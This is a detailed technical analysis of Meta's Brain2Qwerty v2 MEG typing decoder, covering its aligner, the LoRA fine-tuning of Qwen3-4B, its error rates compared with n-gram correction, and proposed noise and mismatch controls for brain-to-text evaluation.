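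A word is correct only if every character is, so the same drop in character error rate corrects more words when the rate is already low. If errors are independent, reducing the rate from 28% to 23% would raise the share of correct five-letter words from 19% to 27%, while reducing it from 10% to 5% would raise that share from 59% to 77%. Madishetty suspects a similar pattern in muscle decoding. A better encoder in version 2 might therefore help most with sentences that are already decoded fairly well, and make little visible difference to the worst ones.

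A wrong space can raise the word error rate more than any other single-character error. If "the boat left early" comes out as "theboat left early", only one of 19 characters is missing, but the word error rate is 50% because one word is wrong and another is missing. In the implant decoder, the ten most common substitutions all involved a space. That may partly be because people make no particular movement between words when they speak. Typists press a key for every space, so version 2's encoder has a movement to detect. The encoder needs to get the spaces right because the aligner uses them to group characters into words.

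## Turning characters into word embeddings

A string of characters leaves out much of what the encoder computed. Suppose that for the first letter of "boat", the encoder gives G a probability of 0.48 and B 0.45. It outputs "goat", as it would if G had a probability of 0.99. A language model that receives only the text can't distinguish the two cases, although it should replace the G much more readily when the probabilities are close. Reducing the brain signal to letters also discards any information it contains about the word as a whole.

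Decoders can preserve this information in several ways. Version 1's beam search kept the letter probabilities and combined them with the n-gram model's. Jayalath and Parker Jones score every word in their small vocabulary at each position in the sentence, then add a weighted log probability from a language model. Version 2's aligner gives the language model an embedding of each word alongside the characters.

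### From letters to words

*Text Without Typing* describes how the aligner builds these embeddings. A small feed-forward network first re-embeds each character, replacing the encoder's list of numbers with a new one. This step is useful because the encoder's embeddings mainly had to distinguish letters, while those in a language model reflect how people use words. The aligner then groups the characters into words at the spaces in the encoder's output and averages the new embeddings within each group:

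word embedding = (f(c₁) + f(c₂) + … + f(cₙ)) / n

Here c₁ to cₙ are the encoder's embeddings of the word's n characters, and f is the feed-forward network.

An average doesn't depend on order, so if each embedding represented only its own letter, "left" and "felt" would get the same word embedding. The conformer can prevent this because its self-attention mixes information from the whole sentence into every frame, so the embedding of the L in "left" can also reflect the letter's position and neighbours.

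Averaging also makes long words more robust to decoding errors than short ones. One badly decoded letter contributes half of the embedding of "to", but only an eighth of the embedding of "sentence". The language model may partly offset this, because many short words are common and can be predicted from context.

### Training the aligner

The aligner learns by contrastive training, which moves its embedding of a word towards the Qwen3 embedding of the correct word and away from the embeddings of other words. If training only moved embeddings towards the correct words, the network could do fairly well by giving every word the same embedding, somewhere in the middle of all the targets.

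*Text Without Typing* describes this training in words, without a formula. A common contrastive loss, which may differ in detail from the one in version 2, is:

loss for word i = −log [ exp(s(i, i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j) / τ) ]

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the aligner's embedding of word i and the language model's embedding of word j. It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The sum runs over all the words in the comparison, including the correct one. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

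The table below applies this loss to "the boat left", with invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1. The share is the fraction inside the logarithm.

| Aligner's embedding of | Similarity to "the" | Similarity to "boat" | Similarity to "left" | Share of the correct word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 98% | 0.02 |
| boat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.35 |
| left | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 21% | 1.55 |

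The average loss is 0.64, and most of it comes from the third word, whose embedding is closer to "boat" than to "left". Training therefore raises that embedding's similarity to "left" and lowers its similarity to the other two words, especially "boat", which has a 58% share.

Real training compares many more words at once, and some of them repeat. *Technical Report on RUNE* (Yang and Duan, 2026) describes a decoder of heard words that compares words in groups of up to 50. Its loss leaves out repeated words, because otherwise a second "the" in the group would count as a wrong answer for the first.

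According to *Text Without Typing*, version 2 adds a rule that training pulls an embedding towards the correct word only if the encoder spelled that word correctly. If the encoder spelled "left" as "keft", the third row of the table would have no matching pair, and the average loss over the other two rows would be 0.19.

The article is unclear about whether training still pushes a misspelled word's embedding away from other words. The formula above could not do this alone, because its numerator requires a correct word. The loss that Yang and Duan use could, because it scores each pair of embedding and word separately as a match or a mismatch.

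The article gives no reason for the rule, but one benefit is that it keeps the aligner from training on mismatched pairs. If the encoder misses a space, the groups of characters after it no longer line up with the words of the sentence.

The drawback is that the aligner isn't trained directly to match misspelled words to the right targets, although help with these words would be most useful to the language model. The embedding of "keft" will be close to that of "left" only if the embedding of the K still resembles that of an L. This is plausible when the encoder gave K and L nearly equal probabilities, but less plausible when it gave K a very high probability.

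The aligner may also train on unusually clean examples. Madishetty found that the facial-muscle encoder got only about 1% of words wrong on its training sentences, far fewer than on new ones. If version 2's encoder is similar and the aligner trains on the same sentences, the rule would exclude few words, but the aligner would receive much messier embeddings when decoding a new recording.

### Wrong spaces and long words

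Space errors change both the number of word embeddings and their content. If the encoder misses the first space in "the boat left early", the aligner averages the seven characters of "theboat" into one embedding. If the character embeddings stay the same, this is a weighted average of the embeddings for "the" (3/7) and "boat" (4/7). If those two embeddings have equal length and are orthogonal, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to "the" and 0.8 to "boat". It still contains evidence for both words, but the language model gets three embeddings for four words.

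An extra space instead splits a word across two embeddings. If "early" comes out as "ear ly", the first embedding may land near that of "ear", which has nothing to do with the sentence. Neither fragment matches a word in the target, and neither does "theboat", so under the rule on correct spelling the aligner has no matching pair from which to learn these cases. The language model has to correct these errors, and it can use the character string, which in both examples has all the letters in the right order.

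Long or rare words can be a problem even when the spaces are right. A language model divides text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and stores an embedding for each token. An unusual surname might take three or four tokens, but the aligner produces only one embedding for it.

*Text Without Typing* does not specify the training target for words with several tokens. The target could be the average of the token embeddings, though this would ignore their order. Using only the first token's embedding would give the same target to different words that start with the same token. Yang and Duan face a similar mismatch when they score candidate words with a language model, and they solve it by adding up the log probabilities of each word's tokens. That gives every word one score, but it doesn't provide one embedding for an aligner to match.

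### The earlier word decoder

Stéphane d'Ascoli and Corentin Bel, two of version 2's developers, had already worked on matching brain recordings to word embeddings in *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*. Its 2024 preprint, *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, describes EEG and MEG recordings of people listening to or reading sentences in Dutch, English or French.

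That decoder builds its word embeddings directly from the brain signal, without decoding letters first. Jayalath and Parker Jones describe a small convolutional network that summarises the three-second window for each word, and a 16-layer transformer that revises the summaries for all the words in the sentence together. Contrastive training brings each result closer to the correct word's embedding from T5-large, another language model. To decode a word, the system picks the candidate whose embedding is most similar to the network's output.

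Version 2 still matches brain signals to a language model's word embeddings, but it has to find the words itself. The earlier decoder was given the number of words and when each began, so it could not merge two words or split one.

Those known starting times also let the earlier decoder guess words from their timing. When Jayalath and Parker Jones gave a network only the intervals between words, it did about as well as the full decoder with real MEG. When the network processed each window separately and could not use the intervals, accuracy with real MEG fell from 22.3% to 9.5%. Accuracy with synthetic signals was 5.8% under the same condition, and guessing among the task's fifty words would be right 2% of the time. The recordings therefore contained some information about the words, though not much.

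A second group found the same weakness. In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, networks that received only the duration of each word ranked the right answer in the top ten of fifty candidates about 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When windows were cut at fixed intervals instead of at word onsets, real recordings measurably outperformed noise in only one of three datasets.

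Version 2's aligner avoids this problem because it doesn't receive the word boundaries. Typed words are also easier to decode than heard words in one respect, since each letter has its own finger movement. Decoders of heard words have often needed repetition to compensate for weak signals. Jayalath and Parker Jones had a word error rate of 65.6% with one recording per word and 36.6% when they averaged the embeddings from five. Version 2 instead averages over the letters of a word that the participant types only once.

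The two systems also use the finished embeddings differently, and Yang and Duan's results suggest that version 2's approach has an advantage. They studied a decoder of heard words that, like the one from 2025, picks the candidates with the most similar T5 embeddings. Six words, including "the", "we" and "she", never appeared in the top ten when they were correct, while "were" appeared there for 43% of all recordings. Yet the scores for "we" and "she" tended to be higher when the participant had heard those words, so the information was present, but other words scored higher still.

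Yang and Duan then trained a simple classifier on the same brain embeddings. Average top-ten accuracy rose from 60.2% to 64.0%, and the six missing words now reached the top ten 68–83% of the time, but the share of correct first guesses barely changed. An embedding can thus be useful even when the closest word is wrong, if the next stage has learned to interpret it. In version 2, the fine-tuned language model can learn to do this because it receives the embedding itself instead of only the closest word.

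### Whether the embeddings carry meaning from the brain

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues credit the fine-tuning of large language models with helping "to extract semantic representations". Meta writes that it lets the system "leverage semantic context". These phrases could mean that the system gives words with similar meanings similar embeddings. They could also mean that it detects brain activity related to what the words mean, which is a much stronger claim.

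The aligner's design supports the first reading but doesn't establish the second. If the encoder identifies B, O, A and T with confidence, the aligner can learn to place that combination near Qwen3's embedding of "boat". That embedding is close to "ship" because of Qwen3's training text, and would be even if the recording captured only finger movements. The rule on correct spelling makes this mapping especially easy to learn, since every matching pair in training has the right letters.

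Training a decoder to predict embeddings that represent meaning does little to establish which signal it uses. The 2025 word decoder matched its T5 embeddings, which also represent meaning, about as well from word timing alone as from MEG. Version 2 could similarly rely on spelling, although that spelling does come from the brain recording.

The signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, and version 1 confused neighbouring keys. Both facts also suggest that the signal reflects spelling more than meaning. Still, it could contain some information about meaning. Participants had to remember the sentence while they typed, and the encoder processes the whole typing period, including the time between key presses. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the letters, so the encoder could learn to use activity related to a whole word if MEG records enough of it.

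The embeddings seem to add something to the text, since Madishetty reports that the language model removed only about six points of word error when given the encoder's characters alone, compared with 16 for the full system. But the extra gain could come from information about either meaning or uncertain letters. An embedding showing that the G in "goat" was nearly a B would help the language model choose "boat" even without any brain activity related to boats.

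Neither *Text Without Typing* nor The Decoder reports a test that distinguishes between these explanations. One such test would build the word embeddings only from the encoder's letter probabilities, which preserve its uncertainty about spelling but discard the rest of its internal representation. If the language model performed just as well, there would be no need to assume that the embeddings carry meaning from the brain.

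Words with two meanings would provide another test. Typing "left" takes much the same finger movements in "the boat left early" and "the left shoe", but the meanings differ. If the aligner's embeddings differed systematically between the two uses, that might indicate a signal related to meaning. But the researchers would have to rule out the influence of neighbouring letters, because the conformer mixes information from the surrounding words into each character's embedding.

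## Fine-tuning a language model on decoder output

The last stage of version 2 uses Qwen3-4B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model had been trained on text and had never received embeddings computed from brain recordings, so it needed fine-tuning to use the aligner's output alongside the encoder's characters.

### Putting brain data into a prompt

A language model first looks up an embedding for each token in its prompt. In Qwen3-4B, each embedding is a list of 2,560 numbers. The rest of the network works only with such lists, so developers can insert a list of the same length from another source. The aligner's embeddings suit this purpose because contrastive training has moved them closer to Qwen3's own.

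The usual method is to reserve positions in the prompt for the embeddings. Suppose the encoder outputs "the goat left early" when the participant typed "the boat left early". The prompt could contain a short instruction, the four decoded words as ordinary text, and four reserved positions filled with the aligner's embeddings. The model would then write its sentence after them. Another layout would put each embedding directly after its word, making the pairing explicit. *Text Without Typing* names the two inputs but doesn't specify how they are arranged.

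The order of the two inputs has some effect because each position in a Qwen3 prompt can draw only on earlier positions. The model generates the new sentence last, so it can use both inputs whichever comes first. But if the embeddings follow the characters, the model can interpret each embedding using the whole decoded string, while it processes the characters without access to the embeddings.

Misspelled words are hard for a language model to interpret because it receives tokens instead of letters. "Left" is a single common token, while "keft" probably breaks into fragments that have little to do with leaving. The model has to learn from examples that such fragments can stand for "left". A good word embedding would make this easier because it gives the model direct information about the intended word.

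### Learning to write the target sentence

The training target is the sentence the participant was supposed to type. The model writes it one token at a time, so the probability of the whole sentence is a product:

p(sentence | characters, word embeddings) = Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, c, e)

Here yₜ is token t of the sentence, c is the character string and e is the set of word embeddings. The standard next-token loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum over the tokens:

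loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, c, e)

For the example above, the model might assign these invented probabilities, treating each word as one token and using natural logarithms:

| Correct next word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| boat | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| left | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| early | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Whole sentence | 0.29 | 1.24 |

About three quarters of the loss comes from "boat", which appears as "goat" in the decoded text, so training mainly raises the probability of "boat" in this context. Over many sentences, the model can learn which mistakes the encoder often makes (G and B are neighbours on the keyboard), how much to rely on the embeddings, and what kinds of sentences occur in the experiment.

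In this kind of training, the model always receives the correct earlier words. When it decodes a new recording, it has to rely on the earlier words it generated itself. If the first few are wrong, it has to continue a sentence that conflicts with the brain data, which training did not prepare it to do.

### LoRA adapters

Adjusting all four billion weights of Qwen3-4B would take a lot of memory, and each participant typed only about 2,400 sentences. Version 2 instead uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves each original matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

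W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developers choose. A computes r weighted sums of the input, and B uses them to adjust the output. The adapter can therefore change the output in only r independent directions, however large W is. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did without the adapter.

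A matrix with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns has 6,553,600 weights. With a rank of 16, chosen here only as an example, B and A have 40,960 weights each, so training adjusts 81,920 numbers, or 1.25% of the original count.

The savings make fine-tuning possible on ordinary hardware. Madishetty used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights, to fine-tune a language model with seven billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. But a model fine-tuned with LoRA could still memorise its training sentences. With a rank of 16, adapters for all the large matrices in Qwen3-4B would have about 33 million weights, many more than the number of words in the 22,000 training and test sentences.

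### Averaging nine adapters

*Text Without Typing* reports that the researchers trained one adapter for each participant and then averaged the nine. The natural way to do this is to average the changes that the adapters make:

W′ = W + (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₉A₉) / 9

Averaging the A matrices and B matrices separately is simpler but can give the wrong result. Suppose two adapters each have one number for A and one for B, both 1 in the first adapter and both −1 in the second. Both products are 1, so the adapters make the same change, and averaging the products preserves it. Averaging the As and Bs separately gives 0 for each, so the change disappears. Starting every adapter from the same initial A makes such conflicts less likely. The article doesn't specify which kind of average version 2 uses.

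Averaging might help because each adapter learns from a small dataset. Some of what it learns should apply to everybody, such as how to interpret the aligner's embeddings, but some reflects chance features of one person's training sentences. If these chance effects are independent and about equally large, averaging nine adapters shrinks them to a third of their typical size (1/√9) and leaves the shared part intact.

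However, averaging also dilutes useful knowledge about individuals. If the encoder often confuses two particular keys for one participant, that person's adapter can learn to correct the confusion, but only a ninth of the correction remains in the average. Some EEG researchers have kept both shared and individual knowledge by training a shared adapter on everyone's recordings and adding a separate one for each person.

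A simpler alternative would be to train one adapter on all nine participants' sentences together. Combined training works better than training on each person alone, but that comparison covers the method as a whole, so it doesn't show whether averaging works better than pooling the data. Both approaches produce a single language model that can be used without specifying who is typing, which would be convenient for a new user.

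### Showing the language model realistic mistakes

The biggest difficulty in training a language model to correct decoder output is finding examples with suitable errors. An encoder makes few errors on sentences it was trained on, so the language model, like the aligner, may train on unusually clean examples. It could then score almost perfectly in training by copying the characters and relying on the embeddings. This would work badly on new recordings, where version 2's encoder gets more than half the words wrong.

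Madishetty avoided this with two-fold cross-decoding. Applied to version 2, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the training sentences into two halves.
2. Train one encoder on the first half and another on the second.
3. Use each encoder to decode the half it did not learn from.
4. Fine-tune the language model on these outputs, paired with the correct sentences.
5. Train a final encoder on all the training sentences and use it to decode new recordings.

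Every training example would then contain the kinds of mistakes an encoder makes on unfamiliar sentences. As with a test set, the data would have to be split by sentence rather than by recording. Each half would also need its own aligner, because separately trained encoders represent characters differently. The aligners' outputs should still be comparable, since both would learn to match the same Qwen3 embeddings.

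These mistakes would be somewhat too severe, because each encoder learns from only half the data. According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to 25% with 90 hours. If the rate falls by the same amount with each doubling of the data, an encoder trained on 45 hours would get about 37% of characters wrong. With five parts instead of two, each encoder would learn from 72 hours and get about 29% wrong, much closer to the final encoder's 25%. This would require training five temporary encoders instead of two.

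Developers can also insert artificial mistakes into correct sentences, for example by replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours. This provides unlimited training text, but real decoding errors come in clusters that random replacements would not reproduce. The altered sentences also have no brain recordings from which to compute word embeddings.

*Text Without Typing* doesn't mention cross-decoding or artificial mistakes when it describes version 2's training. But the final system makes fewer word errors than its encoder, so the language model must have learned to do more than copy the encoder's output.

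### Modality dropout, label smoothing and short prompts

The Decoder names three changes, found by AI agents, that improved results for all participants: modality dropout, label smoothing and shorter prompts. The article doesn't explain them or specify which stage each affected. The first two are common regularisers, which make it harder for a network to memorise its training examples or rely too heavily on one clue.

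Modality dropout hides one kind of input in a random share of the training examples. In version 2's final stage, the character string and the word embeddings would be the obvious inputs to hide. Because Qwen3 was already trained on text, it may rely on the characters early in training and make little use of the unfamiliar embeddings. Hiding the characters in some examples would force it to use the embeddings. Hiding the embeddings in others would prepare it for recordings in which they are poor, and would also allow training on artificial mistakes, which come without embeddings.

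This affects how to interpret version 2's text-only test, in which the language model removed far fewer errors without the word embeddings. If the model was trained only with both inputs and the embeddings were withheld for the test, some of the drop in performance would come from the mismatch with its training. A model trained with modality dropout, or on text alone from the start, would give a fairer measure of what the embeddings contribute.

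Ordinary training pushes the probability of each correct token towards 100%. Label smoothing, with a typical value of 0.1, lowers that target to about 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the correct token is "boat", raising its probability from 90% to 99.9% would reduce the ordinary loss but increase the smoothed one. Smoothing therefore discourages the model from becoming almost certain of sentences it has memorised, which should make it more likely to change its prediction when the brain data support a different word.

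Shorter prompts are a regulariser only in a loose sense. An instruction repeated in every example contains no information about the sentence, and after a few thousand examples the model no longer needs the task explained. Removing the instruction leaves fewer irrelevant tokens for self-attention to learn to ignore and speeds up processing.

Without fine-tuning, a language model gets information about the task only from its prompt. In their decoder of heard words, Jayalath and Parker Jones used Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of version 2's model, without changing its weights. The system's word error rate was 55.2% with a generic prompt and 36.6% with the prompt "A patient communicates a short request to hospital staff". The test sentences were simple patient requests, so this description ruled out many other things a person might say.

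### Rescoring candidate sentences

Jayalath and Parker Jones used their language model for rescoring, the role that the n-gram model had in version 1. It helps choose among possible sentences without writing anything itself. The score for a sentence y with words w₁ to wₙ is:

S(y) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(wᵢ) + λ log p(y | q)

Aᵢ(wᵢ) measures how well the brain recording at position i supports word wᵢ. The second term is the language model's log probability of the sentence given the prompt q, weighted by λ.

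Because the two terms are separate, the researchers could test what each one contributed. The results below use five recordings of each word:

| Information used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings only | 74.3% |
| Language model only | 73.8% |
| Language model with brain data from the wrong words | 88.3% |
| Language model with noise | 97.1% |
| Language model with the correct brain recordings | 36.6% |

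The brain data and the language model each got about three quarters of the words wrong on their own, but together they got most of them right. The brain data helped most with verbs, and the language model helped most with function words such as "the" and "to". Using noise gave a worse result than using no brain data, because the noise gave high scores to arbitrary words and the scoring rule treated those scores as evidence.

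The best λ depends on the quality of the brain data. On development sentences, Jayalath and Parker Jones found that 1.5 worked best with one recording per word, and 0.5 with three or more. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*. Imagined speech gave weaker evidence than heard speech, so the best balance gave more weight to the language model, which also improved accuracy more for imagined speech.

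With rescoring, developers can adjust the balance between the brain data and the language model by changing one number. Version 2's language model has no such setting. It learns during fine-tuning how heavily to weight the brain data, and the balance will be wrong if the training examples are much cleaner than new recordings.

Rescoring also works with much simpler language models and much better signals. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a system that let two people with paralysis type through implanted electrodes by attempting finger movements. The system uses a 5-gram model to improve its sentences.

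### Rewriting text and generating from brain data

The main limitation of rescoring is that the language model can choose only among the decoder's candidates. In the text-only test of version 2, the language model instead receives decoded text and writes a new version. This method is easy to add to an existing decoder because the language model doesn't need the brain data, but a single decoded string leaves out the encoder's lower-ranked predictions.

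Madishetty reduced that problem by giving the language model a list of candidate sentences and letting it write any answer, including one not on the list. The model often failed to pick the best candidate. If it had always picked the best one, the system's word error rate would have been 9.3% instead of 18.5%.

Version 2's language model receives embeddings from the brain recording as well as the decoded text, so it combines rewriting with generation from neural data. It can use evidence missing from the decoded text, and can add, remove or reorder words. But a language model can produce a fluent sentence from almost any input. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, some text generators score almost as well on noise as on brain recordings. The language model's fluency can't fully explain version 2's accuracy, because the encoder gets nearly half the words right without it. Still, noise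 tests like those of Jayalath and Parker Jones are valuable for any system of this kind.

By 2025, researchers working with implanted electrodes had connected an encoder to the rest of the decoder in a single trainable network. Errors in the final sentence can then lead to changes in both the encoder and the language model during training. *Text Without Typing* instead describes a separate training objective for each stage of version 2. If training proceeded one stage at a time, the encoder learned to predict letters accurately, but not necessarily to preserve the information most useful to the language model.

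### Whether version 2 was the first

According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026), Meta calls Brain2Qwerty v2 the first use of a large language model to decode noisy brain activity into whole sentences. This paraphrase may be inexact, since the article also mistakenly says version 2 needs keystroke times, as version 1 did. In its own announcement, Meta calls version 2 "the highest-performing end-to-end pipeline" for real-time sentence decoding from non-invasive recordings, but doesn't claim a first.

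Taken literally, the claim is wrong. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, co-written by some of version 2's developers, describes an earlier example. In work published in 2023, Tang and colleagues used fMRI to guide a language model as it generated text.

The claim doesn't hold even when restricted to MEG. *MAD* (2024) had already proposed an end-to-end system for turning MEG into open-vocabulary text, meaning text not limited to a fixed list of words. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes NeuGPT, which fed tokens made from MEG into Qwen2, a predecessor of version 2's language model. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025), Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones used a large language model to turn predictions of single words into sentences. They reported BLEU scores 1.4 to 2.6 times those of earlier work. BLEU measures how many short word sequences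 the output shares with the target.

These systems decoded language that people heard or read, from which exact words are harder to recover than from typing, and several had very low accuracy. A narrower claim is therefore plausible, namely that version 2 is the first to fine-tune a large language model on non-invasive recordings of typing, and that its output is far closer to the intended sentences than that of the earlier generators.

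## What the language model corrects and what it invents

To find out how much the language model contributes, Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones that use the same encoder. One outputs the encoder's characters unchanged, and the other corrects them with an n-gram model, as version 1 did. The Decoder gives the average results:

| System | Word error rate | Character error rate |
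|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Full version 2 | 39% | 31% |

The full system also had the lowest semantic error rate, according to The Decoder, which doesn't give the figures.

The 43% word error rate comes from version 2's encoder combined with an n-gram language model, the style of correction used in version 1. *Text Without Typing* mistakenly presents it as version 1's own rate. The original version 1 decoded Spanish sentences from other participants, and Madishetty notes that its developers reported only a character error rate. The drop from 43% to 39% therefore measures what the aligner and Qwen3-4B add over the far simpler n-gram model, not progress between the two versions. They remove about one word error in eleven. The n-gram model had already achieved 12 of the 16 points of improvement over the encoder alone.

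### Why words improved while characters got worse

A wrong word counts as one word error however many of its letters are wrong, so a language model can add character errors without adding word errors. If the encoder decodes "road" as "roaf" and the language model replaces that with "stairs", there is still one word error, but character errors rise from one to five.

The averages suggest that this happens often. At the rates in the table, for every 100 words of five characters each (including the space after the word), the encoder gets 55 words wrong and makes 140 character errors, or about 2.5 per wrong word. The n-gram model reduces these to 43 wrong words and 130 character errors, or about 3 per wrong word. The full system gets only 39 words wrong but makes 155 character errors, or about 4 per wrong word, so its wrong words are much further from the target.

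The n-gram model's result is close to what simple spelling correction would achieve. If it fixed 12 words that each had one wrong letter and changed nothing else, 128 character errors would remain, almost the same as the 130 implied by the table. If Qwen3 had done the same for 16 words, 124 would remain. The actual number is about 30 higher, so Qwen3 must have added at least that many character errors elsewhere in the text.

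The n-gram model sees only a few characters at a time and stays close to the encoder's letters. The news site The Decoder reports that the n-gram model rarely produces a real word, but this can only apply to the words it fails to correct, since more than half of its words are right. Qwen3 rewrites the whole sentence. It can fix several words at once when the encoder's output and the word embeddings contain enough information, but it still writes a sentence when they don't.

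### A sentence nobody typed

In an example The Decoder reproduces from the participant with the worst results, version 2 decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only "not" is correct, so the word error rate for this sentence is 6/7, or 86%.

The character error rate is only 55%, because 18 edits are enough to turn one 33-character sentence into the other. Some of this overlap is accidental, since any two English sentences share many letters and spaces. But both sentences have seven words, the third word in both is "not", and the fourth contains "all" ("allowed" and "fallen"). Qwen3 may have built a new sentence around a few correctly decoded letters. The encoder's output for this recording would show whether it did.

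The training method encourages such inventions. During fine-tuning, the correct answer is always a complete sentence, even when the recording is too poor to identify it. The model doesn't learn to withhold an answer unless the developers add examples where that is the right response. With poor evidence, it may assign a small probability to each of many possible sentences, but it outputs only one, and the wording doesn't show how uncertain the choice was. Once the model has written "had she not", a verb such as "fallen" fits far better than "allowed".

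Replacing letters also helps when the participant makes a typing mistake. InfoQ reports that the system can correct misspellings, although its article combines results from both versions. Suppose someone means to type "road" but hits F instead of D. An accurate encoder would output "roaf". Qwen3 can change it to "road", which matches the sentence the participant was supposed to type. When the output is scored against that sentence, "road" counts as correct and "roaf" counts as an error, even though the participant typed "roaf".

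This is also what most users would want, but the system can't always tell a mistake from an unusual word. If a user's friend spells his name "Jon", a language model might change it to "John". Names, medicines and words from other languages can be the most important words in a message, but they are at particular risk because a model trained on ordinary English gives them low probabilities.

### Giving the language model only text

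Madishetty estimates that Qwen3 gains only about six points without the word embeddings, which implies a word error rate of about 49% in the text-only test. This is a rounded, second-hand figure, and The Decoder doesn't mention the test. But Madishetty's other error rates for version 2 match The Decoder's, so the estimate is probably about right.

| Information given to the language model | Word error rate | Gain over the encoder |
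|---|---|---|
| Characters, with Qwen3 | about 49% | about 6 points |
| Character probabilities, with an n-gram model | 43% | 12 points |
| Characters and word embeddings, with Qwen3 | 39% | 16 points |

The word embeddings therefore account for about 10 of the full system's 16 points. Without them, the four-billion-parameter language model does about six points worse than a table of letter counts.

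The n-gram model probably performs better because it has better information. If it works as in version 1, it receives the encoder's probabilities for every character, while the text-only model receives only the most probable letters and has to process misspellings as unfamiliar tokens. The result is therefore good evidence that a decoder should keep the encoder's uncertainty when correcting its output, though poor evidence that n-gram models are better models of English.

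It also leaves open how well Qwen3 would do with the same information as the n-gram model. Developers could have the n-gram model produce a list of likely sentences and then give Qwen3 that list. Madishetty's facial-muscle decoder works in roughly this way. Its first search, which already used a statistical language model, got 23.3% of words wrong. A fine-tuned language model that read the candidates and the detected speech sounds reduced this to 18.5%. The improvement was unlikely to be chance, since its 95% confidence interval was 3.3 to 6.2 percentage points. The two kinds of language model can evidently complement each other, at least with muscle signals.

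Even so, a weak signal limits how much the language model can correct. Madishetty, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the encoder matters most for the final result.

### How much of the sentence comes from the brain

A sceptic could argue that version 2's fluent output is little evidence that it uses the brain recording, because Qwen3 can write fluent English from almost any input. Fine-tuning has also fitted the model to the kind of sentences used in this experiment. If the score also rewards ordinary English, a system that ignored the recording could still appear to work.

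Jayalath and Parker Jones combined the 2025 word decoder, which relies heavily on word timing, with the language model Qwen3-8B and found that the decoder added nothing useful. On a set of simple patient requests, with one recording per word, the combination got 77.3% of words wrong, compared with 73.8% for the language model alone.

Version 2's encoder gets 45% of words right without Qwen3, and the full system adds another 16 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from combining uncertain letters with knowledge of English, much as people do when they listen to a bad phone line, and this is a legitimate part of decoding. But if some of the test sentences were in the model's training data, part of the gain would disappear when a user typed something new.

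Several controls could separate these possibilities. The simplest is to replace the brain recording with noise and run the full system. The score then shows how well the language model does with no information about the target. The noise should resemble MEG, or the encoder may react to it in ways that never occur with real recordings. Jayalath and Parker Jones gave their noise the same average and variance as real recordings for every sensor at every moment.

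Even matched noise lacks the structure of brain activity, so a second control uses real recordings paired with the wrong sentences. Jayalath and Parker Jones found this control harder to beat. Version 2 decodes each sentence separately, so researchers could run the basic form of this test on existing outputs by scoring each one against another sentence's target. They could also give Qwen3 the characters from one recording and the word embeddings from another. If the output mostly followed the characters, the embeddings would have less influence than the text-only test suggests.

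Neither control detects memorised test sentences, because noise and mismatched recordings don't provide the few correct letters the model would need to recognise one. Researchers would need to search the training text of all nine participants for copies and close variants of the test sentences, then recalculate the error rate without the test sentences that match. They should also search for the system's wrong answers. If "had she not fallen down the stairs" appears in the training text, the model probably recalled it when the evidence was poor; otherwise, the model composed it.

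For version 2, neither The Decoder nor *Text Without Typing* reports a noise test, a test with mismatched recordings or a check for overlapping text. The tests that they and Madishetty describe compare ways of processing real recordings, so they don't show how well the language model would score without brain data. Jayalath and Parker Jones applied their synthetic-signal control for keystroke timing only to version 1.

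### Why some scores barely notice the brain

Noise controls are especially important for scores based on similarity of meaning. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) tested three systems that turn MEG into text, using more than 60 hours of recordings from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories.

Their own system converts the recording of a whole sentence into one embedding of the sentence's meaning, and a separate model writes a sentence to match that embedding. They compared it with the word decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues and with BrainECHO, which converts MEG into a representation of sound and passes that to a speech recogniser. One of their measures was BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to match each word in the output with the most similar word in the target. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

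| System | BERTScore, real MEG | BERTScore, noise | Word error rate, real MEG | Word error rate, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landau and colleagues | 0.830 | 0.819 | 192.5% | 264.8% |
| BrainECHO | 0.828 | 0.825 | 101.8% | 101.2% |
| Word decoder | 0.820 | 0.794 | 87.1% | 99.4% |

A BERTScore of 0.83 is only 0.01 higher than the score for noise, because most of the score comes from features that almost any English sentence shares, such as common words and ordinary grammar. The ranking by BERTScore is also misleading, since the word decoder has the lowest score with real MEG but the largest improvement over noise. Some of that improvement may come from the word timings it receives.

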